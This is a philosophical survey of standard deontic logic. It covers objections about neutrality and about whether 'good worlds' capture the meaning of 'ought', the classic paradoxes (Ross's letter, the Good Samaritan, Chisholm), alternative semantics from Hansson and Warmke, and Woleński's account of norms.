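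The requirement also threatens other principles, such as the theorem O(p ∧ q) → Op, which Nair considers. An example from Michael Zimmerman shows how an ethical theory can reject this theorem. A former girlfriend invites you to her wedding. It would be best to accept and behave well, worse to decline, and worst of all to accept and misbehave. If you accepted, you could behave well, but you wouldn't. Some consequentialists say that you ought to do something just when its outcome would be better than the outcome of not doing it. On this view, you ought to accept and behave well, but it is not the case that you ought to accept, because you would misbehave if you did.

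These consequentialists may be wrong, but as Nair explains, the neutrality objection to SDL depends only on whether theirs is a genuine ethical theory. Some philosophers have a similar complaint about classical predicate logic, in which it is a theorem that something exists. They agree that something exists, but consider this an empirical matter that logic shouldn't settle.

### Innala's case against neutrality

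Innala argues that deontic logic cannot meet the requirement. In Innala's account, a philosophical logic has formulas, readings of them in ordinary language, a formal semantics and an informal explanation of what the semantics represents. With only the formulas and their readings, nothing but the author's private understanding connects Op to "you ought to pay the tax". Explaining the connection requires a semantics, but writing one involves decisions that exclude theories reasonable people hold.

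Systems throughout philosophical logic are not neutral between philosophical views. Innala cites a survey of eleven systems that combine necessity with "all" and "some". These systems differ, for example, on whether "everything is necessarily physical" implies "necessarily, everything is physical". The inference looks doubtful if there could have been things that don't actually exist, such as ghosts. Logics of time must build in assumptions about whether time is discrete and whether it is linear. Even classical logic excludes the view that some contradictions are true. A strict neutrality requirement would count against all these systems, and Innala would rather give up the requirement.

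Deontic logics also embody more specifically ethical assumptions. On a Kantian view, if one person ought to do something in certain circumstances, then so ought anyone else in those circumstances. This inference fails in Feldman's utilitarianism, where obligations also depend on particular features of each person's situation. Innala adds that mainstream systems assume that obligation statements are true or false, which some philosophers deny. He calls a logic strongly non-neutral if different accounts of obligation make different formulas valid, and weakly non-neutral if they make the same formulas valid but their models reflect different ethical theories. Weak non-neutrality shouldn't trouble anyone who regards the good worlds as a placeholder, since different ethical theories can fill in a placeholder differently.

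An obvious response to strong non-neutrality is to leave out every disputed formula. Kantians could then add their principle as a premise, and Feldman could decline to. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, extends this idea to all deontic principles. In SDL, O is a logical word with a fixed role, like "and", whereas F in predicate logic is a blank. Pigden favours an operator logic by S. T. Kuhn that treats O as a blank too. Its only theorems are propositional tautologies and their substitution instances, such as Op ∨ ¬Op. It omits K, D and necessitation, so anyone who wants to use such principles has to state them as premises and defend them.

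This logic is neutral among moral theories, but it isn't specifically about obligation. Its theorems would still hold if O meant "my neighbour hopes that". Innala reaches a similar result by considering Bengt Hansson's suggestion that O should describe norms rather than prescribe. On the most literal version, Op means that a given code contains the norm that p. But a code might contain the norm that you pay the tax and keep the receipt without containing a separate norm that you pay the tax. O(p ∧ q) → Op would then fail, and Innala thinks that only the tautologies would be left.

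According to Innala, the best we can get is relative neutrality, in which one formal framework represents many ethical theories by ranking the worlds differently for each one. For example, "John ought not to pour boiling water over Katie" is true on an ordinary moral ranking, but it may be false if John and Katie are textile engineers testing protective clothing and the ranking reflects their professional duties.

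Innala acknowledges the substantive assumptions in his preferred system, which excludes moral dilemmas. Sartre described a young man who could join the fight for a free France or stay with his sick mother. Innala says that if one choice is better, the young man ought to make it. Otherwise the choices count as equal, and he ought to do one or the other. This is a respectable answer, but people who believe in moral dilemmas would reject it, and their disagreement with Innala would be about ethics.

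### Three awkward codes

Three small codes show where SDL is not neutral.

| What the code does | In symbols | Principles that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Demands p and demands not-p | Op and O¬p | D |
| Demands nothing | no true formula of the form Or | necessitation |
| Demands p and forbids p ∨ q | Op and O¬(p ∨ q) | K and necessitation, together with D |

The contradictory code requires you both to pay the tax and not to pay it. Dropping D lets the logic represent this code, but only with an empty set of good worlds. Everything is then obligatory, even repaying your friend, though the code had no rule about that. Pigden objects that there are moralities with conflicting obligations in which not everything is obligatory. Innala thinks the problem is smaller if we index obligations to persons and times. Everything would be obligatory for you at the moment of the dilemma, but other people's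 duties and your own later ones would be unaffected.

The empty code conflicts with necessitation, which makes it obligatory that you either pay the tax or don't. SDL can approximate this code by counting all four worlds as good. Then no contingent statement is obligatory, and paying and not paying are both permitted. This fits a code that permits everything better than it fits the absence of any code. Schwarz imagines a world without sentient beings or anything else that could introduce norms, where nothing is obligatory and nothing is permitted. But in SDL, Pp is equivalent to ¬O¬p, so if nothing were obligatory, everything would be permitted. Warmke sketches an amended semantics in which necessitation fails, so tautologies need not be obligatory.

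A long statute might in effect require you to pay a tax (p) and forbid you to make either that payment or another (p ∨ q), though nobody would openly demand this. As Innala points out, legislators don't foresee every logical consequence of what they enact, and they sometimes forget an earlier norm. K and necessitation make p ∨ q obligatory whenever p is, so D then excludes a prohibition on p ∨ q. No world satisfies both rules, even though they are not negations of each other.

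Under a milder code, p is obligatory but p ∨ q is neither obligatory nor forbidden. The code consists of Op and ¬O(p ∨ q). K and necessitation are enough to rule it out, without D, even though you could meet its only requirement by paying the tax.

### Must a code be possible to follow?

Defenders of SDL can reply that its principles state only what any code must satisfy if people are to follow it. Schwarz defends D along these lines. According to Innala, von Wright saw that formulas like O(p ∧ q) → Op need assumptions about rationality if O describes actual norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes mention the common claim that necessitation excludes only normative systems with no normative force.

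The reply works best for D. You can't both pay the tax and not pay it, so nobody can comply with the contradictory code. That is a fact of logic, and people can accept it whatever their moral views. But D implies the stronger claim that you are never under both obligations. Getting from the fact to D requires the further premise that demands nobody can jointly meet do not all create obligations. This is a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can", which conflicts with some moralities. Pigden's example is Luther, who held that God foreknows everything necessarily. It follows that every human act is necessary, yet divine law forbids some of these acts. Pigden doesn't defend Luther's view but thinks it absurd to suppose that logic alone could refute it.

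So as a defence of D, the reply does rest on a normative claim. Suppose a tax office fines you if you pay and fines you if you don't. If you object that you couldn't really have been under both obligations, you are arguing against the fines, and the tax office could disagree without contradicting itself. Defenders might say instead that legislators ought to write codes that people can follow. This is sensible, but it is also a norm, and a code that violates it is still a code, though a bad one. They could also stipulate that nothing counts as a code unless people can follow it. That isn't a moral claim, but it would put the tax office's rules outside the scope of the logic without showing that you are free of them.

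The reply gives no support to necessitation or K. Everybody complies with a code that demands nothing, and it is easy to comply with the milder code that demands p but denies that p ∨ q is obligatory. Uzquiano suggests a different defence of these two principles, which reads O in terms of what follows from the norms in force. On this reading, Op means that p is true wherever everyone complies fully with the code. Since "you pay the tax or you don't" is true everywhere, it is obligatory, but this adds nothing to anyone's duties. K holds for every code as a matter of logic, and D adds only the factual assumption that full compliance is possible.

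The consequentialists in the wedding example could agree with all of this. They would grant that you can't comply with a demand to accept and behave well without accepting, but they deny that you ought to accept, given that you would go on to misbehave. SDL thus becomes neutral between them and their opponents only because O no longer expresses the claim they disagree about.

Nair prefers to give up neutrality and treat deontic logic as a very abstract theory of its subject, to be tested against moral arguments as well as other evidence. For those who would reserve the word "logic" for something neutral, Nair suggests calling SDL a formal system and still comparing it with what moral philosophers say. Either way, SDL's principles need to be defended as claims about what people ought to do. Reading O in terms of compliance protects K and necessitation from moral objections but leaves open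 whether O still means "ought".

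## The objection that good worlds match no meaning of "ought"

Some critics doubt that O means "ought" on any reading, because truth in all the good worlds matches nothing that people mean by the word. They make three separate complaints, which are easy to run together:

- Underdetermination: the legal, moral and prudential "ought" all fit the same truth conditions, so nothing makes a model about one of them in particular.
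- Mismatch: whichever meaning you choose, some theorem of SDL comes out false.
- Circularity: you need to know what is obligatory before you can pick out the good worlds, so the good worlds can't explain obligation.

A critic shouldn't raise the underdetermination and mismatch objections together. If every meaning of "ought" makes some theorem of SDL false, then no meaning fits SDL, and the critic can't also object that several do.

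### Too many meanings

Suppose the fine for not paying is the only thing in the tax example that affects your interests. Then the prudentially good worlds are w1 and w2, the same as the legally good ones. So "legally, you ought to pay the tax" and "for your own good, you ought to pay the tax" have the same truth value at all four worlds, although they mean different things.

A larger model could separate the two by including worlds where the tax office never issues fines, but nothing in it would mark one set of worlds as the legal one. In the example, if you exchange "you pay the tax" and "you repay your friend" throughout, the model of the law becomes the model of morality, in which the good worlds are w1 and w3.

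W. V. Quine raised a similar objection to modal logic in general. He held that a formal semantics can assign truth values to sentences with "necessarily" without explaining how people use the word. Muffato (2018), in *Semantica dei mondi possibili e accessibilità deontica*, considers this the hardest of Quine's objections to avoid. Applied to obligation, the objection is that the truth conditions don't give the meaning of "ought", because the same truth conditions fit several meanings of the word, and an account of a word's meaning should distinguish that meaning from others.

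This conclusion doesn't threaten the logic, because a semantics for O can aim to describe only what legal and moral obligation have in common. Under van Fraassen's neutrality requirement, which Innala rejects, this kind of openness is even a virtue. Anyone who wants to discuss law and morality together can give each code its own set of good worlds and its own operator. Still, one of those operators is legal only because we have decided to read it that way, and the critic is right that the formalism doesn't supply the reading.

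### Ross's letter

The mismatch objection targets the SDL rule that if r follows logically from p, then Or follows from Op. Hansen calls this the inheritance rule in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*. In *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, Sven Ove Hansson (2002), not the Bengt Hansson who proposed ranking the worlds, attributes most of the major paradoxes of deontic logic to this rule, which he confusingly calls "necessitation". To make the objection, a critic has to find, for each meaning of "ought", a case where Op is true and Or is false.

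The best-known case began as a puzzle about commands. In the 1930s, Dubislav and Jørgensen suggested deriving one command from another by taking the statement that describes obedience to the first, inferring a second statement from it, and turning that into a command. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross replied in 1941 that "Post the letter!" would then imply "Post the letter or burn it!" Someone who burned the letter would have obeyed a command, though only a derived one. Hansen adds that even the worst conduct would obey infinitely many derived commands, which makes them poor guides to behaviour.

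In the deontic version, if you ought to post the letter, you ought to post it or burn it. This inference is valid in SDL for the same reason as the inference from "you ought to pay the tax" to "you ought to pay the tax or repay your friend".

Logicians disagree about whether this is a problem. Von Wright first called the formula "odd" and later "not in the least paradoxical". The formula sounds wrong because it suggests that you may choose between posting the letter and burning it. But it doesn't imply that you may, and you don't burn the letter in any of the good worlds. "You ought to post it or burn it" is bad advice because it leaves out the more useful fact that you ought to post it.

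Hansen describes two readings of O on which the inference is harmless. One interprets O in terms of compliance, and the other takes Op to mean that a sanction follows if p is false. If you incur a sanction by not posting the letter, you will usually also incur it if you neither post nor burn the letter.

Rejecting the inference also creates a problem. Since an act is permitted when it is not forbidden, denying that you ought to post or burn the letter means accepting that you may do neither. You would be permitted to leave the letter in a drawer even though you ought to post it. As Schwarz points out, if an act entails a violation of some norms, it is hard to see how those norms could permit it. This is a good reason to keep the inference and attribute its oddness to how people use "or".

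Sven Danielsson tried to block only the bad cases. In SDL, O(A ∧ B) implies OA. Danielsson allowed this step only if B can be either true or false when A is false. Posting the letter is logically equivalent to (post or burn) ∧ post. Deriving O(post or burn) from this would require a possible case where you post the letter but neither post nor burn it. No such case exists, so the rule blocks the inference.

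Hansen shows that an additional obligation brings the paradox back. Suppose you also ought to write the letter.

1. By agglomeration, you ought to post the letter and write it.
2. Posting the letter is equivalent to the conjunction of "you post it or burn it" and "you post it or don't burn it".
3. So it ought to be that you post it or burn it, and that R, where R is "you post it or don't burn it, and you write it".
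4. R can be true when you neither post nor burn the letter, because you might write it and leave it in a drawer. R can also be false then, because you might not write it.
5. Danielsson's condition is therefore met, and you ought to post the letter or burn it.

Danielsson's rule also blocks inferences that people rely on. A ban on stealing no longer implies that you are forbidden to steal and read Proust. Whatever isn't forbidden is permitted, so, Hansen remarks, people who know about the ban may still wonder whether readers of Proust are allowed to steal.

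### Obligations that depend on wrongdoing

In the paradox of the Good Samaritan, which goes back to Arthur Prior, you ought to help an assault victim. You can help him only if there has been an assault. By inheritance, there ought to have been an assault.

This resembles Ross's paradox, but here the premise is false in the model, whereas Ross's premise is true in the model and his conclusion sounds odd. The premise is false because good worlds contain no assaults and therefore no victims to help. Helping an assault victim is even forbidden, since it happens in no good world.

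No other choice of good worlds avoids the problem. Let a be "someone assaults the man" and h be "you help him as the victim of an assault". We want both O¬a and Oh to be true. But h entails a, so inheritance gives Oa, and D rules out having both Oa and O¬a. Lennart Åqvist's paradox of the Knower has the same form. Suppose Smith has robbed Jones, and the police ought to know it. People can know only what is true, so by inheritance the robbery ought to happen.

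The same difficulty affects much of ordinary law. If you damage your neighbour's fence, you ought to pay compensation. Muffato notes that it makes no sense to call a payment "compensation" if nobody has suffered wrongful damage. The good worlds, where you leave the fence alone, therefore contain no compensation. Some obligations exist only because of how the world in fact is, and *Arguing from Facts to Duties and Conversely* (2002) concludes from them that being obligatory has nothing to do with what happens in ideal or optimal worlds.

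This conclusion is too strong. The function G already lets obligations depend on facts, as with the law about top hats, because different worlds can be good from different standpoints. From a world where you have damaged the fence, the good worlds could be those where you have damaged it and paid. Compensation would then be obligatory, but so would the damage. SDL can't represent that you ought to compensate your neighbour and also ought not to have needed to.

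A ranking of worlds can represent both, as with Lewis's robbery victim. Muffato describes a ranking in which the worlds without damage come first, followed by those with damage and compensation. So you ought not to cause damage, but given that you have caused it, you ought to pay. A ranking represents the Good Samaritan's duty in the same way.

A ranking doesn't remove the inheritance rule, though. If you ought to compensate your neighbour given the damage, then given the damage you also ought to either compensate your neighbour or burn down the house. Sven Ove Hansson gives a more serious example, in which you are morally required to take a boat without its owner's consent and use it to rescue someone drowning. Inheritance implies that you ought to take the boat without consent, but Hansson objects that you have no obligation to do that in isolation.

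Hansen answers a similar case, in which you ought to keep the window closed and play the piano. SDL implies that you ought to play the piano, even though it may be forbidden to play with the window open. On the compliance reading, this means only that you can't satisfy the norm without playing, not that playing is enough. Likewise, you can't carry out the rescue without taking the boat, but taking the boat and going fishing wouldn't fulfil the obligation to carry out the rescue.

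### Acting as if the world were ideal

In the 2006 paper *Ideal Worlds*, Hansson turned these examples into a general objection. Nobody does wrong in an ideal world, so nobody there has a duty to prevent wrongdoing or make up for it. According to Rodríguez, Hansson concludes that models with ideal worlds imply that we should act as if we lived in one, which is often bad advice. For example, people in an ideal world might leave their doors unlocked, but we probably shouldn't.

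Żełaniec (2017), in *The Challenge of the K-Principle in Deontic Logic (and Well Beyond)*, considers a way out. People in ideal worlds may comply with rules about fighting injustice, but only trivially, as you keep a promise to water someone's plants if they have none. This makes the ideal worlds consistent with such rules, but it doesn't help anyone who faces an actual injustice, because nothing that happens in those worlds shows how to fight it.

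Muffato describes a related worry about psychology. People in an ideal world never suffer from weakness of will, trust one another to be strong-willed, and foresee the effects of what they do. Comparing our world with such a different one may not help us much in deciding how to act. The wedding guest in Zimmerman's example has this problem. It would be best to accept the invitation and behave well, but that is a reason to accept only if the guest will in fact behave.

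Rodríguez grants that SDL can't account for duties that arise from the violation of other duties. But he argues that this calls for a more complex model, with less than ideal worlds as well as ideal ones. The less than ideal worlds presuppose the ideal ones, so the ideal worlds still have a role. They explain a first level of intuitions, such as the intuition that whatever is obligatory is permitted.

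Whether Rodríguez is right about presupposition depends on what "ideal" means. Calling a world less than ideal requires the idea of a world without violations if it means that people violate obligations there, but not if it means only that the world is worse than some other, because a ranking can go on upwards without end. Rodríguez anticipates this point and replies that "ideal" means only that people meet their obligations, not that a world is best all things considered. But he then relies on the notion of obligation to say which worlds are ideal, so he faces the circularity objection and has to explain where that notion comes from.

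### The attack on axiom K

Żełaniec traces the problem to axiom K, according to which O(p → q) and Op imply Oq. In one of his several everyday counterexamples, you ought to declare your income, and you ought to pay the appropriate tax if you have declared it. K then implies that you ought to pay the tax even if you never declared the income, which Żełaniec thinks would be bizarre. This example isn't very convincing, since someone who hides income usually still owes tax on it.

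His example about a promise is better. You promise to tell me if you see a certain person again, and you have an independent obligation to see her. By K, you ought to tell me that you have seen her. But if you never see her, telling me that you have would be a lie. Hansson has a similar case in which you ought to come to a conference and ought not to come unannounced. It seems to follow that you ought to announce your visit, but you shouldn't if you are going to stay away.

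Roderick Chisholm's well-known paradox of 1963 adds an explicit instruction for the case where someone fails to do the right thing:

1. A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

By K, the first two statements imply that he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. The last two imply that he ought not to. Axiom D rules out having both obligations, yet the four statements seem consistent. Dropping K alone wouldn't give a sensible result, because agglomeration would still combine the obligation to go with the obligation not to tell. He would then be obliged to go without telling his neighbours.

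All these examples change the situation partway through. While you can still see the person, you ought to see her and tell me about it, and the conclusion that you ought to tell me is unobjectionable. Once you can no longer see her, it is doubtful that you still ought to see her, so one of the premises of K is no longer true. Żełaniec allows that attaching times to the obligations might help. But the man in Chisholm's example may be unwilling to go while there is still time. His case requires conditional obligations of the kind that a ranking provides, and K can remain true of the unconditional ones.

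Żełaniec suggests that K seems obvious only because of the "seductive" picture of possible worlds. People find out what is obligatory by consulting statutes and customs, or by asking what would make the greatest number happy, not by inspecting distant worlds. They are looking for a relation between people and actions in this world, and such relations often do not behave as K requires. For instance, it may not be far from A to B or from B to C, but still be far from A to C.

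This is a fair account of how people find out about obligations, but it is compatible with the usual truth conditions. You can read a statute to learn what the law requires and then describe those requirements as a set of worlds where people obey them. Żełaniec also leaves open which worldly relation obligation is. If obligation is the relation of being written down in a statute, K fails, but then Innala's result applies and hardly any logic of obligation is left. Żełaniec doesn't insist on dropping K, although he thinks that K, as people now understand it, "seems to be flatly wrong".

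### Ranking actions instead of worlds

In his 2002 lecture, Hansson proposes giving up the idea that to be obligatory is to be true in every world in a set. He instead ranks actions directly and asks how the ranking should constrain what is obligatory.

Hansson gives two counterexamples to the natural idea that anything at least as good as an obligatory action is itself obligatory. First, suppose you ought to return a borrowed car on time. It would be even better to wash it and fill the tank first, but you don't have to. Second, suppose you ought to visit your sick aunt. Entering her flat with your left foot first is just as good as visiting her in any other way, but it isn't obligatory.

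He therefore compares the ways of failing to act. If p is obligatory, and failing to do q is at least as bad as failing to do p, then q is obligatory too:

Op ∧ (¬p ≥ ¬q) → Oq

Here ≥ means "at least as good as". For example, if you ought to work hard, and being drunk is worse than not working hard, then you ought not to be drunk. Hansson calls this property contranegativity. If permission is defined in the usual way, it is equivalent to the simpler principle that whatever is better than something permitted is also permitted.

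Ross's letter shows how this works. Suppose posting the letter has a value of 10, keeping it in a drawer 4, and burning it 0. An action's score is the average of the values of its best and worst possible outcomes, which is one of the methods Hansson considers. An action is permitted if it scores at least 3.

| Action | Possible outcomes | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post the letter | posted | 10 | permitted |
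| Don't burn it | posted, kept | 7 | permitted |
| Neither post nor burn it | kept | 4 | permitted |
| Don't post it | kept, burned | 2 | forbidden |
| Burn it | burned | 0 | forbidden |

You ought to post the letter, because not posting it is forbidden. But you are permitted to neither post it nor burn it, so you have no obligation to post it or burn it, and Ross's inference fails. Hansson proves that for a complete and transitive ranking, every O of this kind obeys the inheritance rule exactly when no action ranks above another that it entails. The table violates this condition because "neither post nor burn it" entails "don't post it" and scores higher.

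The table also shows a problem with rejecting Ross's inference. Keeping the letter is permitted but not posting it is forbidden, even though anyone who keeps the letter fails to post it. If we raise the pass mark to 5, keeping the letter is forbidden too, but then you ought to post it or burn it after all. No pass mark avoids both results, because with P defined as ¬O¬, one of them must hold. Hansson's logic lets us avoid Ross's conclusion, but only by accepting a permission that is at least as strange.

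SDL corresponds to another way of scoring actions, by their best outcome alone. SDL permits an action if you perform it in at least one good world, however bad the other worlds are where you perform it. "Don't post it" and "neither post nor burn it" then both score 4, so one can't be permitted without the other. Hansson describes judging by the best outcome as an extremely risk-taking way to make decisions. This makes his complaint about ideal worlds more exact, since what SDL permits depends only on how well things could go.

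He shows that the ranking his alternative uses can't guarantee axiom D. If we raise the pass mark above 10 in the example, every action is forbidden, so you ought to post the letter and you ought not to. He considers six ways of deriving the ranking of actions from a ranking of complete alternatives. Three lead to principles he finds clearly implausible. The other three do better, but the principles that characterise them are complicated and hard to grasp. He concludes that deontic logic still lacks a plausible semantics as simple as that of SDL.

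### Ideals that leave things open

Craig Warmke changes a different part of the semantics, replacing the set of ideal worlds with the property of being an ideal world. He takes from Leibniz the idea that properties have other properties as parts. For example, being an animal is part of being a dog. On his account, p is obligatory when being such that p is part of being an ideal world.

Unlike a possible world, such a property can leave questions open. The usual model needs two good worlds to represent a tax law that doesn't cover private debts. Warmke needs only one property, which includes paying the tax but neither repaying your friend nor failing to. If the property had to settle every question, everything would be either obligatory or forbidden.

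To recover SDL, Warmke requires the property to include every theorem of SDL, never include both p and ¬p, and include q whenever it includes p and p → q. He thinks that being ideal lacks some of these features, and he treats the new semantics as a starting point for other logics. In his amended version without necessitation, the property need not include tautologies. This blocks the usual derivation of Ross's conclusion, which starts from the premise that the tautology "if you post the letter, you post it or burn it" is obligatory.

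But Warmke also treats an action as permitted when its negation is not part of the ideal. So if the ideal includes posting the letter but not posting-or-burning it, you are again permitted to leave the letter in a drawer. The new semantics isn't much help with compensation either, because an ideal that included both causing no damage and paying compensation for damage would be impossible to live up to.

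### Is the account circular?

Muffato's circularity objection, which doesn't depend on any theorem, starts from the idea that the meaning of O is what it contributes to the truth value of Op. Since Op is true when p is true at every acceptable world, the meaning of O depends on the meaning of "acceptable". To avoid a circle, we must be able to understand "acceptable" without understanding O. But Muffato argues that a world is acceptable only if the people who have the obligation there fulfil it. He claims that we can't apply either "acceptable" or "obligatory" without relying on the other, not that they are synonyms.

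He also presents the objection as a regress. Suppose whatever is obligatory at a world is also obligatory at the worlds that are good relative to it. If Op is true at w, then it is also true at each world v that is good relative to w, and we can ask what makes it true there. The answer refers to the worlds that are good relative to v, where the same question arises.

The regress is less troubling than it looks. SDL doesn't require obligations to carry over from a world to its good worlds. Even where they do, as in the tax example, we can determine whether Op is true just by checking whether you pay the tax at w1 and w2. We can read that from the table of worlds, which contains no information about obligation. A regress arises only if we have to know what is obligatory at w1 and w2 before we can count them as good.

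As for the circle, truth conditions need not be definitions. Logicians say that "p and q" is true when p is true and q is true. This would be useless to someone who didn't understand "and", but it is correct and lets us prove which inferences are valid. In the same way, the clause for O can show how obligation is related to permission and to logical consequence without defining obligation. Muffato himself mentions P. F. Strawson's distinction between reducing a concept to others and showing how it is connected with them. He allows that the semantics usefully links properties of the accessibility relation with axioms, though he considers this value "only heuristic".

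Muffato thinks that an attempt to reduce "ought" to something else faces the same problem if "preferred" replaces "acceptable". If an explanation of "preferable" again refers to what happens in preferable worlds, it is no less circular. If "you ought to pay the tax" simply means that paying is preferable to not paying, then the explanation does not need possible worlds. Preferences may also depend on a hidden "ought". On some theories, to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be, and a preference determines which desires ought to come first.

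These problems arise for some accounts of preference, but not for every way of choosing good worlds. A utilitarian can rank worlds by their total happiness without using any word for obligation. That ranking might be wrong, but it isn't circular. One can also start from norms, as in Schwarz's online textbook *Logic 2*, where a world is ideal relative to some norms if everything in it conforms to them. Circularity arises only when someone picks out the good worlds by what is obligatory and then uses them to explain obligation.

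The circularity and underdetermination objections therefore both concern the interpretation of the good worlds, and a different structure wouldn't answer either. Someone could still ask whether Hansson's ranking of actions or Warmke's ideal was legal or moral, and where it came from. Ross's letter is also mostly a matter of interpretation, because the theorem is harmless if O describes what compliance requires.

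Duties of compensation are different because SDL can't make the compensation obligatory and the damage forbidden from the same standpoint, however we interpret the good worlds. The structure has to change, but the change can be as small as ranking the worlds or adding times. Linguists are also looking for limited repairs. For example, *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) deals with apparent failures of modus ponens by letting the available information constrain interpretation, while keeping the standard possible-world values.

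## How a code of norms picks out its good worlds

One way to avoid the circle is to start with a code of norms and count a world as good if everyone in it obeys the code. Woleński (1982) works this idea out formally in *Deontic sentences, possible worlds and norms*.

Woleński holds that a sentence such as "you ought to pay the tax" is true or false only relative to a code. For example, it is true relative to the tax law and false relative to the rules of a chess club.

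### From decisions to worlds

Woleński takes norms to be decisions by an authority, such as a sovereign or a moral reformer. He rejects the view that norms are a special kind of sentence, partly because of Max Black's argument that people issue, adopt, follow and break norms, but nobody can break a sentence. Sentences only describe what the authority has already decided.

The authority's decisions give a set X of basic obligations. Woleński requires X to be finite and consistent. No obligation in X may follow from the others, and X may not contain theorems of deontic logic, such as the obligation to pay the tax or not pay it. A normative function f then assigns a set of worlds to X:

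f({OA₁, …, OAₘ}) = the set of worlds where A₁, …, Aₘ are all true

A single norm can be represented as an obligation paired with a set of worlds where people fulfil it. For example, if the code is "pay the tax, repay your friend" and you live in w4, where you do neither, then w4 is in neither norm's set.

| Norm | Worlds where you obey it |
|---|---|
| Op: pay the tax | w1, w2 |
| Oq: repay your friend | w1, w3 |
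| The whole code | w1 |

A world is good for the code if it belongs to the set for every norm in the code, and here only w1 does. The usual truth conditions then make p ∧ q obligatory, although the authority never decided on the conjunction. The norm about the tax determines that w1 and w2 are the good worlds for the tax law, which earlier examples simply stipulated.

Nothing comparable determines the norms. Woleński denies that norms are true or false, and describes the normative function as something an authority imposes on the world from outside. His construction explains why w1 is good relative to the code, but gives no reason to accept the code. It also suits legislation better than custom, since it is hard to say who decided that friends should repay one another. But the function itself works for any consistent list of norms, whether or not anyone decided on them.

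### Leaving out the actual world

Oddly, the function f chooses only among worlds other than the actual one, so the actual world is never good. Woleński's reason is that "from a purely logical point of view" we must suppose that people violate some obligations in our world.

This reason seems too weak. "If obligatory, then true" can't be a theorem, because logic has to allow for violations. But that requires only that violations be possible. Whether people actually break a given code is an empirical question, and some codes are easy to obey.

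The restriction also gives strange results when people obey. If w1 is the actual world, you have paid the tax and repaid your friend. The restriction excludes w1, and no remaining world satisfies both norms, so the code has no good worlds, everything is obligatory, and axiom D fails. If the code contains only the tax norm, the one remaining world where you pay the tax is w2, where you don't repay your friend, so repaying your friend comes out as forbidden.

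A defender of the restriction could add a duplicate of w1 to the model, since Kripke's semantics allows two worlds to agree on every atomic sentence. The duplicate would be good even when w1 itself is actual. But if every world has a duplicate, each obligation has the same truth value as it would if the actual world were eligible to be good. The restriction therefore either does harm or has no effect, and it is better to drop it. A world where people break the code is not good anyway, because one of the norms is unfulfilled there.

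### Jørgensen's dilemma

Woleński treats norms as decisions mainly to solve a puzzle that the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen published in the late 1930s. On the standard definition, an inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "Pay the tax!" is neither true nor false, so it apparently can't be a premise or a conclusion. Yet some commands seem to follow from others. Hilpinen (2006), in *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions*, quotes Jørgensen's example that "Love your neighbor as yourself!" and "Love yourself!" seem to imply "Love your neighbor!" Alf Ross called this problem "Jørgensen's dilemma".

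One of Jørgensen's suggestions was to replace each command with the statement that somebody is issuing it. Such statements are true or false, but they don't support the inference, because someone may issue the first two commands about love without issuing the third.

Woleński answers that norms have no logical relations, because decisions can't imply anything. The relations hold between the deontic sentences that are true relative to the code. Let s be "you love yourself" and n be "you love your neighbour". The two commands make O(s → n) and Os true relative to the code. In every world where you fulfil both, n is true, so On is also true relative to the code, even if nobody decided on it. Norms can still be incompatible, as when one requires p and another requires ¬p, but Woleński calls this an algebraic relation, which means that the two sets of worlds don't overlap.

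Woleński also analyses the words an authority uses to create a norm. In the 1982 paper, he treats "I state that you ought to pay the tax" as a performative utterance that expresses the authority's decision but can still be understood as an indicative sentence. Jarmużek, Klonowski and Palczewski (2020) explain in *Deontic Relationship in the Context of Jan Woleński's Metaethical Naturalism* that his later work distinguishes the act of creating a norm, the resulting norm, and the utterance that expresses it. On this account, "I order you to pay the tax" is true if the order takes effect, and its truth makes "You ought to pay the tax" true.

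Rodríguez wants a logic of norms themselves. He starts from a distinction between two directions of fit, which he credits to Elizabeth Anscombe. If you describe a room as tidy and it is a mess, your description is wrong and you should correct it. But if you order someone to tidy the room and it stays a mess, the person's conduct should change, and nothing is wrong with the order. Rodríguez proposes that someone who prescribes p is selecting worlds where p is true as the good ones, rather than describing what happens in the good worlds.

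He doesn't work out what it means for one selection to follow from another, but there is an obvious way to do it. Ordering both payments selects w1, and ordering the tax payment selects w1 and w2. Selecting only w1 already rules out w3 and w4, which is all the order to pay the tax does. So the second order follows from the first. This requires the sentence p to be true or false at each world, which was never in doubt, but it doesn't require either order to be true.

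Both answers therefore rely on the same sets of worlds, and to some extent they differ only over whether to call the relations between these sets "logic". They differ more substantially over Jørgensen's example. For Woleński, one command only seems to follow from others, since strictly only the corresponding sentences do. Rodríguez can accept that the command itself follows, but he then has to accept that logic extends beyond what is true or false. Both answers are better than the common practice of denying that norms have truth values and then assigning them truth values in the semantics without comment. Rodríguez cites David Makinson's verdict that this practice is unprincipled and close to inconsistent.

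### Norms and reports of norms

A traffic official may use the sentence "you must drive on the right" to lay down a rule, and a travel writer may use it to report a rule that already exists. Von Wright drew attention to this ambiguity in *Norm and Action* (1963). In the first case the sentence expresses a norm, and in the second a norm-proposition, which is the true or false statement that a certain code contains the norm.

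The difference matters most when the sentence contains "not". Von Wright's example is "You ought not to open the window", which can forbid you to open the window, permit you to leave it closed, or report that nobody has ordered you to open it. The third reading isn't a norm, and it is compatible with an order to keep the window closed.

In 1969 the Argentine philosopher Carlos Alchourrón showed that the logic of norms and the logic of reports about norms (norm-propositions) coincide only when the code in question is complete and consistent, so that it settles the status of every act and never both requires and prohibits the same one. A single logic for both would have been enough for Woleński's approach, and von Wright thought that norm-propositions reflect the logical properties of the norms they are about.

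Åqvist (2008), in *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions*, turns Alchourrón's ideas into a possible-world semantics. Alongside O and P, he introduces an operator for what an authority has laid down, which I will write as N. "NA" means that A follows from the authority's rulings, and it is true if A is true at every world compatible with those rulings. A norm-proposition is then a combination of N with an ordinary deontic sentence:

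| Norm-proposition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The authority makes p obligatory | NOp |
| The authority prohibits p | NO¬p |
| The authority permits p (strong permission) | NPp |
| The authority's rulings are compatible with permission for p (weak permission) | ¬N¬Pp |

O and P obey the axioms of SDL, including D. The axioms for N resemble K and necessitation, so the rulings are closed under modus ponens and whatever is necessary follows from them. There is deliberately no counterpart of D for N, because there may be no world compatible with all of an authority's rulings.

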